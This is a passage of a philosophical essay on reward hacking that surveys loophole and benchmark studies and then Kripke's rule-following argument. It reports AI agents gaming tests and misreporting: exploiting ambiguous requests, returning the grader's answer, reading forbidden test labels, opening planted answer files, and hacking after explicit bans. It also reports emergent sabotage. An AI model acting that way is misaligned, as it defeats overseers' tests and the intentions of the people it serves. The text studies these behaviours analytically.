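In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave similar problems to 14 language models, all since overtaken by newer ones. In one experiment, the model had a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and was told to keep as many as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them. Giving away one ring arguably complies, but someone who asks for some rings probably wants more than one.

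The researchers also asked each model whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Eleven of the 14 always answered "more than one", and the other three were all small models. Some of those that answered correctly used the loophole anyway. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, regardless of how many objects it had or what they cost. In a sample of its reasoning, it noted that "some" was ambiguous and chose the smallest number that would satisfy the request. It had been instructed to keep as many objects as it could, so it went against the user's intent partly to serve the intent of whoever wrote those instructions.

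Ullman says in a *Science* article, quoted in Simanaitis's *Artificial Intelligence and Loopholes* (2026), that models can't yet infer the spirit of a request from its literal words. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for simple requests. But choosing between "one" and "more than one" is an easy test, and a model that passes it may still misread a long, complicated instruction.

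A second experiment used sentences whose conditions can be grouped in two ways. Suppose a tax law says that people pay 30% if they live in Texas and are married or have donated to charity, and otherwise pay 10%. An unmarried New Yorker who has donated pays 30% if donating is enough on its own, but 10% if only Texans can owe the higher rate. Choi and colleagues also gave each model the same case with the two rates swapped, to see whether it would change its reading to get the lower tax. The larger models sometimes did.

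Here the models disagreed sharply about intent. Choi and colleagues asked whether the government would prefer the client to pay more or less, and counted "more" as correct. One model gave that answer 96% of the time and another only 4%. Several reasoned that higher rates might encourage tax avoidance or slow the economy. But the question was about what a government would like to happen, not what its law means. A government that wants more revenue may still pass a law that lowers the tax on donors. No legislature wrote this law, so there was also no drafter's intention to settle the grouping. The disagreement therefore mainly shows how easily a study can ask about the wrong intention, rather than how well models understand intent.

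METR's test of o3 is closer to a real case of reward hacking, because METR asked about o3's own plan to return the grading program's answer. o3 answered every time that the plan didn't fit the user's intention, so the hack is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding of the task. Still, METR got ten answers from one model about one plan, which is like asking one person the same question ten times. A model's answer to a later question also doesn't establish that the same judgement played any part in its reasoning during the task.

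Models can also apply a standard differently to themselves. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a small coding model that had learned to trick its tests. The model still identified the tricks as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way of preventing hacking.

### Two judges and a table of data

Researchers who measure reward hacking at scale usually have language models label the runs, so they often check whether two models give the same labels. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) did this in *BAITBENCH* for 1,258 runs by seven AI agents. Each agent had to predict a value from a table of data and could see its score on a public test. The researchers planted a shortcut that would raise this score but not the score on a hidden test.

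In one task, each row of data belonged to an "entity", such as a user or a device, and the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test. An agent could therefore predict a value by averaging that entity's earlier values instead of learning from the other columns. The hidden test contained only new entities, so this method was useless there. In another task, the public test contained near-copies of training rows. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so an honest agent could do no better than chance.

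Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave the same label to 93.6% of the runs. Some of this agreement would occur by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for that, on the same scale as the Fleiss' kappa that Zhang and colleagues calculated for their judges. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

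The Claude judge called about 55% of the runs reward hacking and the GPT judge about 59%. Two judges who handed out labels at random at these rates would agree on

$$0.55 \times 0.59 + 0.45 \times 0.41 \approx 0.51$$

of the runs. Kappa is then about $(0.936 - 0.51)/(1 - 0.51) \approx 0.87$, which is high.

On the coin-flip task the judges still agreed on 86.4% of the runs, but kappa was only 0.52. Both judges labelled most of these runs honest, so chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in how far above 50% a score had to be before each judge considered it suspicious rather than noise.

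The judges' instructions defined reward hacking and named the shortcut in each task, and the evidence included the score on the hidden test, so they were checking runs against a shared description more than working out what anybody had intended. They may also have agreed because language models learn from much of the same text. A third judge from another developer, GLM-5.2, agreed with each of them on more than 93% of runs, but that doesn't rule out either explanation.

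A person might reasonably have questioned some of the judges' assumptions. In half the runs, the agents were told that the goal was simply to get the best score, with no mention of new entities. If a company wants to predict next month's spending by its existing customers, averaging each customer's past spending is a sensible method. It is a hack only if the company wants a method that also works for new customers. The judges were told whether to treat this method as a hack before they saw any runs, and they agreed on 96.7% of the runs in that task.

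The judges' instructions also settled a question in the agents' favour this time. Prasad and colleagues had forbidden the agents to use the test labels except through the scoring program. On the coin-flip task, agents often read the labels anyway and used them to compare candidate solutions. The judges were told not to count this as reward hacking unless it affected the final submission. Judges who cared more about whether the agents followed instructions would have labelled many of those runs differently, and they might have agreed with each other just as well.

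The researchers also collected 31 human labels, mostly for difficult runs. Leaving out unclear cases, each model judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 runs. The two judges agreed in 23 of the labelled runs, and the human disagreed with both in five. The sample is too small, and too deliberately weighted toward difficult runs, to show how often the judges are wrong overall, but it does show that they can agree on a verdict a person rejects.

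### The same ranking with different thresholds

Judges agreed much less in Fu, Drabla and colleagues' *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in running software. Four language models rated runs for suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.3 or higher counted as suspicious and 0.85 or higher as an exploit. All four judges scored 2,272 of the 3,000 runs. Nearly all the other runs lacked a full set of scores because at least one judge refused to assess them.

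Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% of the shared runs as suspicious or worse, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 20%, Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 28%, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. The table compares each pair of judges. Its last column gives the rank correlation of their scores, which is 1 if both judges put the runs in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Judges | Same category | Kappa | Rank correlation |
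|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.5% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.7% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra | 44.4% | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 51.0% | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra | 58.8% | 0.31 | 0.64 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra put barely half the runs in the same category, but they ordered the runs more similarly than any other pair of judges. This can happen if one judge is stricter. Suppose one judge gives three runs scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.28, and another gives the same runs 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60. Both rank the runs in the same order of suspicion, but the first calls all three honest and the second calls two of them suspicious.

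Fu and colleagues conclude that the judges agreed more about relative suspicion than about categories, but this conclusion depends heavily on the pairs of judges that include GPT-6 Astra. In the three pairs without it, kappa and the rank correlation are nearly the same. Small gaps between the two statistics mean little because they measure different things.

We would expect this pattern if "reward hacking" is a vague term. People can agree about which of two men is balder without agreeing that either is bald. The judges might then have drawn different but acceptable lines through the same range of behaviour. But the pattern doesn't prove the term is vague, because the judges might instead have had the same line in mind and used the numbers differently, as strict and lenient teachers do. Fu and colleagues think task information in the judges' instructions caused some of the disagreement, and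 say their analysis doesn't show which judge was most accurate.

Together, the two benchmarks suggest that agreement depends on how much the instructions specify in advance. Zhang and colleagues' judges, who had to apply OpenAI's broad written specification to requests chosen to test its limits, also reached much less agreement than was found in the BaitBench study.

### Planting the hacks in advance

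Another way to deal with disagreement is to decide beforehand which actions count as hacks, so that no judges are needed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does this with a set of text games called Hack-Verifiable TextArena. Each game runs inside a simulated file system where the designers planted opportunities to cheat. In Wordle, for example, the agent has to guess a hidden word, and one of the files contains the answer.

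Each planted hack comes with a test,

$$h(\text{obs}, a) \in \{0, 1\},$$

which gives 1 if taking action $a$ after observing $\text{obs}$ triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise. Every action passes through the program that runs this test. If an agent opens the file with the answer, the program records a hack, and nobody has to interpret the agent's behaviour. Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%.

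This removes disagreement about what happened, but the designers still had to decide what to call a hack. Some of their choices are hard to dispute. The rules of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs, forbid putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The designers changed the program to allow this move, but an agent that makes it is still breaking a rule of the puzzle.

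It is less clear that opening the file with the Wordle answer is a hack. The standard instructions tell the agent to follow the rules of the game but don't mention the other files, and the program records a hack as soon as the agent opens the file. The designers acknowledge that an agent might open it out of curiosity, and that a weaker model might trigger a planted bug by accident. They argue that many hacks were deliberate, citing reasoning in which models recalled the rules before breaking them. They also found that a model that had hacked once nearly always hacked again.

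They also tried clearer instructions. Hack rates fell when the prompt instructed the agent to follow the rules strictly, and fell further when it explicitly forbade hacking, but they didn't reach zero. Some of the agents that stopped may have assumed hacking was allowed because the earlier prompt didn't forbid it, but this can't explain why others continued after an explicit ban.

Planted hacks are therefore most useful for comparing models or testing ways to prevent cheating. They can't show how often people would agree about hacks in ordinary use, because designers choose cases that a program can recognise. The airline upgrade that Anthropic and the benchmark's grading treated so differently would be a poor choice for a planted hack, because the designers would first have to decide whether it was a hack.

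### What a model learns when the prompt permits a hack

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues), a November 2025 study from Anthropic, found that permission affects what a model learns from its behaviour, which suggests that permission is more than a label observers attach to that behaviour. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as attempting to sabotage code.

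When the training prompt presented the same cheating as acceptable, a technique the researchers call inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating led to much less misbehaviour of other kinds. One explanation is that rewarding a model for something forbidden teaches it to disregard what people want more generally, whereas if the cheating is permitted it learns only to cheat. Another is that the model learns to associate the cheating with the permissive prompt, so training changes its behaviour less in other contexts.

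Under either explanation, the wording of the prompt made the difference. Anthropic presumably preferred honest solutions in both versions of the training, and the researchers gave permission to limit the damage. The study is therefore evidence about stated permission, not designers' private wishes. A model can learn about those wishes only from what designers say and reward.

Telling a model not to cheat doesn't necessarily stop it from cheating. In half of their runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule against gains from shortcuts, which lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. The rule had a larger effect on how agents described their work. In matched pairs of runs where the agent used the shortcut both times, it openly questioned the method's validity in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% of runs with it. More of these agents seem to have recognised that the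 shortcut was unwelcome when given the rule, but they still submitted it.

### Agreement about people who don't exist

Participants in the loophole studies agreed fairly well about what Avni's mother wanted, but she is fictional and had no thoughts that could make them right. They shared an understanding of what parents normally mean when they say such things. That understanding is a real standard that people can use to criticise Avni, but it doesn't show what anyone actually had in mind.

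With real people, the usual meaning of a request is good evidence of what they want, but it can mislead everyone at once. In one of the stories that Choi and colleagues used, a worker who is asked to put "some paper" in a printer adds a single sheet. Most observers would call this a loophole, but they would all be wrong if the manager who asked wanted only one sheet, to print a one-page test.

We can imagine the mistake because we suppose that the manager could correct them. Similarly, a benchmark's designers could tell a unanimous panel of judges that it had misunderstood the task. This suggests that an intention is more than whatever observers agree on. It is less clear what makes the manager's correction true, especially if the manager never thought about the number of sheets when asking for paper. We couldn't find that out by adding judges or getting higher values of kappa.

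## Whether any fact fixes what a designer meant

A manager who asks for "some paper" without thinking about the number of sheets may find a single sheet in the printer and say, "That isn't what I meant." If that is true, something about the manager or the situation ought to make it true. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that it is very hard to say what this could be. The book is best known for its argument about people, but it also has a long footnote about machines, which Kripke expanded in a 1984 lecture. The machine version is easier to follow because we can usually ask a machine's designer what it is meant to do.

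### Machines and their programs

In the lecture, Kripke argued against the view that mental states are like the states of a program running on the brain. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a transcript. To work out 68 + 57, an old mechanical adding machine should add 8 and 7, write 5, carry one and finish with 125. If a gear sticks and the machine fails to carry, it shows 115, and we say that it has malfunctioned. But a stuck gear obeys the laws of physics just as well as a turning one. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and about four hundred years ago physicists stopped describing what objects are supposed to do.

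Kripke concludes that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program. The stuck gear is a fault if our machine is running a program for addition, but not if it is running an odder program on which 115 is the right output. Feser (2012) points out in *Kripke contra computationalism* that under the second program, a gear that turned freely could be the fault.

Asking what the machine would do if nothing went wrong doesn't help, because the question is circular, as Buechner (2011) explains in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*. We have to set breakdowns aside to identify the function the machine computes, but we need to know that function to tell which outputs are breakdowns.

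We seldom notice the problem because people designed our machines to run particular programs, and we go by what those people intended. If a machine had, in Kripke's phrase, just fallen from the sky, we would have no designer's intention to go by.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports that models trained on addition got nearly every sum right up to the length of the numbers in their training, and that accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. The paper treats this as a failure to learn the rule. But each model also perfectly computed another function, the one that matched all its answers. We call the model a bad adder because the researchers were trying to teach it to add.

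### Looking inside the machine

Some philosophers think that we can say what a machine computes without asking anyone. Stabler (1987) argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the usual explanation of how a physical object can compute a function needs only a minor, non-circular addition to avoid Kripke's criticism. A former programmer who commented on Feser's post makes the more practical objection that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could open it and see from its circuits whether it added.

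Opening the machine would help, because a calculator that switched to a different rule for large numbers would probably need extra parts, which an engineer could find. But the engineer would also have to interpret the circuits. A gate might, for example, output a high voltage only when both of its input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for 1, the gate computes "and". If high voltage stands for 0, it computes "or", because the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. The engineer also can't always see which parts have failed, and another commenter gives the example of a fuse, which does its job by burning out.

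Even if Stabler is right, we can't infer what a machine should compute from what it does compute. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's boat agent circled in the lagoon, but we could know every number in its network and still need to know what the researchers wanted before calling the circling a fault.

Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, accepts that malfunction depends on people's intentions but denies that this makes it any less real. Driver's licences and debts wouldn't exist without minds either, and they are still part of the world. For Baker, an artefact malfunctions if it fails to perform its intended function when a competent operator tries to use it for that function in the conditions it was designed for. A car without petrol therefore isn't malfunctioning. The function must also be physically possible, so a perpetual motion machine that stops isn't malfunctioning either.

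On this definition, the boat malfunctioned. Racing was possible, and the agent was playing the game the researchers had trained it on. An office-cleaning robot that causes damage on a factory floor hasn't malfunctioned, because its designers built it for offices. If it causes damage in a small workshop at the back of an office, it is less clear whether it has malfunctioned, since the designers may never have decided whether such a workshop was included. Baker's account therefore makes malfunction about as determinate as the intention behind the artefact. It gives good reason to treat reward hacking as a real fault, but it assumes that designers' intentions have definite content.

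Another question is whose intentions count when a machine's users are not its makers. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, asks which user gets to stipulate what a computer is computing, and leaves the question open.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's argument about people starts with someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. We ask this person for 68 + 57, and they answer 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" they have always meant a different function, "quus":

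$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The number 57 is only an example, since everyone has some limit beyond which they have never added. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and can grant that the person remembers everything they have ever done or thought. The sceptic asks what makes it true that they meant plus and not quus. Kripke agrees that the quus story is absurd, but if it is false, some fact ought to make it false.

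The person's past answers can't be that fact, because every sum they have done has the same answer under both functions.

They might reply that they were following an instruction, not just copying examples, such as "Count out the first number of marbles, count out the second, and then count the whole heap." The sceptic can ask what they meant by "count". Perhaps they meant a procedure that matches counting unless one of the two smaller heaps has 57 or more marbles, in which case it gives 5. They could add an instruction about how to understand "count", but the sceptic could reinterpret those words too, and so on for each further instruction, which is known as the regress of interpretation. A mental picture of addition has the same problem, because it could also stand for more than one function.

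A more promising idea is that meaning depends on what people would say, and not only on what they have said. The person was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, which excludes this version of quus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems with this idea:

- *Finitude.* Some numbers are so large that nobody could take them in within a lifetime, so nobody is disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers.
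- *Error.* Suppose that Smith regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. If meaning is only a matter of dispositions, Smith means some other function and gets it right.
- *Normativity.* A disposition concerns what someone will say, while meaning plus by "plus" seems to bear on what they should say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning really is normative in this way.

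If no fact fixes which interpretation of a rule was meant, any answer fits some interpretation and conflicts with another, so no answer is right or wrong. Wittgenstein stated this paradox in section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations*, and Kripke took it to be the central problem of the book.

### Winning and quinning

Suppose that designers say they want an agent to win a boat race. Let *quinning* mean winning the race, unless the course has a lagoon where three targets keep reappearing, in which case it means circling there for points. If the designers have never thought about such lagoons, everything they have said and done about winning fits quinning equally well. A boat that circles in the lagoon has quinned, so if quinning is an admissible interpretation of what the designers wanted, the circling isn't definitely a hack.

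OpenAI included the game among its racing benchmarks, which counts against the interpretation that only points matter, but not against quinning if none of the other races had a lagoon of this kind. Writing "finish ahead of the other boats" wouldn't have ruled out quinning either, since "finish" could have a special meaning for lagoons. Even if Crispin Wright is right that a sincere statement of intention normally settles what the speaker intends, the sceptic can still ask what the words of the statement mean.

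The designers' dispositions seem to be a better candidate for fixing what they meant. If someone had described the lagoon to them before training, they would surely have said that the boat should leave it and race. This disposition rules out quinning as defined here, but the problems of error and finitude are at least as serious for designers as for people doing sums. The people who judged video clips of a robot hand were disposed to approve when the hand only seemed to hold the object. If they meant whatever they were disposed to approve of, the hand did what they meant and the researchers had nothing to fix.

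Designers also reach the limits of their dispositions much sooner than people who add. Philosophers use the example of numbers too large to add, but people who use AI commonly receive work too large to check. For example, designers may ask an agent for a secure program and receive several million lines of code. Nobody could read all of it and form an opinion, so there may be no answer to how the designers would judge it on its merits.

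### Behaviour that fits many sets of preferences

The problem of error has a mathematical relative, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove for a system that tries to learn what a person wants by watching them. Let $\pi$ be the person's policy, $R$ a reward function that represents their preferences, and $p$ a "planner", the procedure that turns preferences into behaviour, with all its biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the person if

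$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the system knows $\pi$ perfectly. It still can't work out $R$, because every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. For example, a planner that ignores preferences and always produces $\pi$ fits any reward function.

People usually deal with this sort of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. But some very simple explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are useless. One uses a reward function, $R_\pi$, which gives 1 for whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, and it implies that they never make mistakes, so if they miss a train, they must have wanted to miss it.

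Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a pair. A program that can generate $\pi$ needs very little extra code to generate the degenerate pair. A realistic account of the person would also have to separate their preferences from their biases and say exactly how strong each bias is, including, for instance, that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. So a system that favored simple explanations would probably choose the degenerate one. The proof requires a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, and the claim that realistic accounts are more complex rests on informal arguments.

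Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic account from its opposite. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so the behaviour also fits someone who wants the reverse of everything we thought they wanted and consistently acts against their own wishes. In physics, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, points out, it makes no practical difference which of two theories we use if they always make the same predictions. With preferences it can make an enormous difference, because a machine that served $R$ would do the reverse of one that served $-R$.

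The same argument applies to designers. When they object to a boat that circles, they may have wanted it to race and written a bad reward, or they may have wanted it to circle and be bad at recognising when they have got what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the second explanation by assuming that designers are fairly good at writing rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because observation alone can't supply it. They think people must share many such assumptions, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

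The theorem is about what we can infer from behaviour. It is compatible with the person really having one set of preferences, which something other than behaviour might reveal. Kripke's sceptic claims that no fact about the person's mind or behaviour settles what the person meant. However, the theorem applies even when the person's dispositions cover every situation, as $\pi$ does, because they still wouldn't separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

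### What might exclude the deviant rules

David Lewis thought that the world itself helps to exclude quus. On his view, some properties are more natural than others, and when several interpretations fit our use of a word, we mean the most natural one. Adding does the same thing with every pair of numbers, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Burgess, who finds the idea hard to believe, compares it to cutting a diamond, where a few light taps can split the stone along a plane that was already there and that the taps could never have traced. Paul Boghossian objects that "natural" makes sense for physical properties but has no obvious meaning that also covers mathematical functions.

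Lewis's approach handles quinning well, since quinning is winning with an arbitrary exception. It is less reassuring about proxies, because when we have little other evidence of what designers wanted, a preference for natural goals might favour the written reward over the messier goal they had in mind. For example, "get as many points as possible" is a tidier goal than "race well, in the way people normally play this game".

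Simon Blackburn tries to repair the appeal to dispositions by comparing people to a glass. A glass is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps people are likewise disposed to add numbers that they will never live to consider. Boghossian replies that an ordinary glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be an ordinary glass, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. A person with that brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives someone with an ordinary brain the potential to be world champion.

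Jared Warren's 2020 version concentrates on errors. What people mean depends on the answers they reliably give in normal situations, when they are not drunk, exhausted or drugged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this doesn't rule out someone who means a quus-like function and reliably gets it wrong, unless "normal" already includes meaning addition. Warren could fairly answer that there is no such person, because on his theory anyone who reliably gives sums in normal situations means addition. The account works for designers who were sober and well rested when they objected to the boat. But the people who approved of the robot hand were presumably sober too, and the camera angle misled them. To exclude their answers, we would have to count a situation as normal only if the judges can see whether the hand is holding the object, and that would rely on our own view of what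 they were trying to judge.

John McDowell rejects the sceptic's assumption that words, pictures, feelings and anything else in a person's mind mean nothing until someone interprets them, which is an assumption that starts the regress. He thinks that understanding often involves no interpretation. A driver can stop at a red light without first choosing among theories of what red lights mean, because she was trained in a practice that other drivers share. If that is right, the designers simply meant the boat to race, and that thought applies to lagoons without a further thought to interpret it.

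Many philosophers find this unsatisfying, since we can still ask what makes one way of going on correct. McDowell would say we should stop expecting an answer that doesn't already mention meaning. This seems reasonable for addition and red lights, where training leaves almost everyone doing the same thing. It helps less with the airline's rule about changing tickets, because people with the same training disagree about whether an upgrade gets round it.

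Kripke suggests, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we give up looking for the missing fact. We may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if Jones's answers agree with ours often enough and aren't bizarre when they differ. This way of talking is useful because, when we want to buy five apples, we need to know which grocers count as we do. Similarly, we may say that the designers meant the boat to win if they use "win" as we do and correct the boat when we would. We could no longer say so if they watched the boat circle and called that winning.

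But the community has also dealt with only a limited number of cases, so the sceptic can ask what makes its rule plus and not quus. In practice, people keep correcting one another as new cases come up. Barman and colleagues note that language models get less of this correction in tests, because a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgements. Correction also works only where people agree about what needs correcting, so it quickly excludes quinning but can't yet settle cases on which careful judges disagree.

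### An argument that proves too much

If the sceptic is right, nobody means anything by any word. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable". It is also hard to accept consistently. For instance, treating talk about meaning as a useful fiction requires rules for when to use the fiction, but on the sceptic's view there are no facts about what any rule requires, including those.

The sceptical argument can't show that designers' intentions are any less determinate than the rest of what people mean. If no fact makes it true that the designers meant winning, then no fact makes it true that an accountant means addition, or that people who value honesty don't value some quus-like variant of it. An accountant who enters 5 for 68 + 57 has made a mistake, and no auditor would accept a defence based on quus. A defence based on quinning should also fail for a company whose agent circles in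 a lagoon. We may not know which reply to the sceptic is correct, but whatever excludes quus will very likely exclude quinning too.

This objection seems right, but it rules out only contrived interpretations of what a designer meant. Hart's toy car in the park differs from quus because sensible people could hold that the rule covers it or that it doesn't, neither reading contains an arbitrary exception, and shared training doesn't settle which is right. The same is true of the airline upgrade. The case that designers' intentions are partly indeterminate has to rest on examples like these, which would be just as much of a problem without quus.

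Kripke's argument does make it hard to believe that designers have a complete set of instructions in their heads, which the written reward copies badly. The replies to his argument appeal instead to natural divisions in the world, to people's reactions in normal conditions, to training in a shared practice, or to correction by others. Designers can therefore have a definite intention about a lagoon they never imagined, but much of what makes it definite lies outside their own plans.

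### Rules and tactics

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply Wittgenstein's argument to AI. Their "interpretation problem" is that any rule or goal has an unlimited number of interpretations, so an inventive machine may find a valid one that we don't approve of. They argue that greater precision can't solve this, because no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. The danger grows with the machine's power to affect the world, so a Go program can do little harm however strangely it plays.

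Badea and Artus take their main example from American football. Players invented the flying wedge, in which the team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. It broke no rule and worked very well, but it was dangerous and dull to watch, so the authorities banned it. The rules had never mentioned skill or artistry. Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have realised how much they valued skill and artistry until the wedge threatened them.

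This is a good example of an incomplete rule, but it isn't much like quus, because everyone agreed about what the rules said and the wedge was legal on their ordinary reading. Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maximiser, another of their examples, uses up everything it can reach to make paperclips. It understands "more paperclips", but its goal leaves out nearly everything else its makers care about. The difference matters to designers because adding a rule can help when the existing ones are incomplete, as football's ban on the wedge did by stopping players from using it. A new rule would be no help if every rule were open to endless reinterpretation.

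Badea and Artus distinguish an AI system's mistakes about facts from its mistakes about what it ought to do, and they count specification gaming as the second kind. To reduce such mistakes, they propose giving machines values as well as rules, and teaching the values partly by example. They accept that a value such as honesty is itself open to interpretation, but they see this as an advantage because it lets the machine improvise.

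They also recommend values that depend on particular people, such as being trusted by one's trainers, because we can measure these by asking those people. This avoids having to define trustworthiness, but a machine can win trust by seeming trustworthy, just as the robot hand won approval by seeming to hold the object.

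## What gives an intention its authority

Even if we knew exactly what a designer meant, we could still ask why a system ought to do it. Suppose the designers of an office-cleaning robot want clear desks because they believe people work better at them. If they are wrong, they have made a mistake by their own standards and should probably give the robot a different task. If they are right, we can ask why it matters that people work better. The designers may mention the company's profits or the happiness of its staff, and we can ask why those matter too.

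Asking what justifies a reward function, and then what justifies that answer, leads to a regress of justification. A reward function is judged by the designers' intention, because they wrote it to carry that intention out. The intention is judged by what they want after thinking it over, and those considered wants are judged by their values. It is much less clear what their values should be judged by. Ancient sceptics argued that any such series of justifications must go on forever, return to an earlier step, or stop at something with no support. Most theories about the authority of human values rely on either a stopping point or some kind of circular justification.

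### From instructions to values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, discusses six things designers might make an AI system follow, and finds a problem with each. If a man tells his household assistant, "Wake me at six," an assistant that follows *instructions* literally could wake him at six in the evening. Gabriel's example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that.

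The man *intended* to get up at six. But intentions can be foolish, misinformed or cruel, so the assistant might look at his behaviour instead. He has switched off every alarm this month and slept until eight, which suggests a *revealed preference* for sleep. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences have much authority. People choose things that harm them, some want to harm others, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want very little.

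The assistant could follow the man's *informed preferences*, meaning what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts. He doesn't know that his train has been cancelled, and if he did, he would rather sleep. Yet a rational and well-informed person can still want something harmful. If the man has a fever, he might insist on getting up even though staying in bed is in his *interest*. Interests aren't decisive either, since stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. If the man has promised to drive a neighbour to hospital at half past six, his *values* may require him to get up.

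Each item can be criticised by appeal to the next, but the next doesn't always have more authority. The man could reasonably say that his plan to get up is what he really wants and that his habit of sleeping through alarms is the mistake. Gabriel favours principles that combine several items, such as letting people direct an AI system as they like unless this would harm someone else.

The same kind of criticism applies to companies. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI system can do exactly what its operator intends and still have bad effects. They describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a count of daily active users at a social media company, and then quarterly revenue in the market. A recommendation system that raises revenue has met the company's intention, but the users may have good reason to complain.

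Gabriel's list ends with what the agent morally ought to do "as defined by the individual or society". That leaves open what would make the individual or society right.

### The coin detector and the robot

The origin of human purposes may help explain what gives an intention its authority. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that people get their purposes from natural selection much as machines get theirs from people.

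Dennett starts with the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector enters a certain physical state and accepts the coin. Some metal slugs put it into the same state. We call accepting a slug an error only because the people who built and use the machine want it to detect quarters. Otherwise we could equally well describe it as a detector of quarters and slugs, and then it would never be wrong.

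Now suppose someone ships the detector to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, size and material as American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The detector accepts them just as it accepted quarters, but an American quarter now counts as a slug. Different events count as the detector's errors, although nothing inside it has changed.

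Dennett considers the detector's first response to a quarter-balboa. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the detector because it could recognise these coins, recognising them is already its function, and its first response is correct. If the detector arrived in Panama by mistake, its first response means nothing, although people may soon find a use for the detector.

Few philosophers would object to this account of a coin detector. Most would say that the detector, like an encyclopedia, has only *derived intentionality*, which is meaning or purpose that someone else gave it. ("Intentionality" here means being about something or directed at something, so beliefs and sentences have it as well as intentions.) People's own thoughts seem to have *original intentionality*, which is meaning or purpose of their own.

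Dennett's second example is meant to weaken this contrast. Someone wants to hibernate until 2401 and needs a machine to protect the capsule for about four centuries. A fixed installation couldn't move if anyone decided to build a motorway through it, so the sleeper designs a giant robot that can carry the capsule away from danger and look for energy. The sleeper can't give it orders, so it has to make its own plans. If other people have the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots or form alliances with them. Some of its projects may last a century, and another robot may persuade it to abandon its mission.

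If artefacts have only derived intentionality, then however clever this robot becomes, its purposes derive from the sleeper's. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes people and other animals as survival machines for their genes, and Dennett concludes that human purposes are derived in the same way as the robot's. They come from natural selection, which has no foresight and doesn't represent anything. Dennett counts this as an advantage, because if our purposes came from another mind, we would have to ask where that mind got its own.

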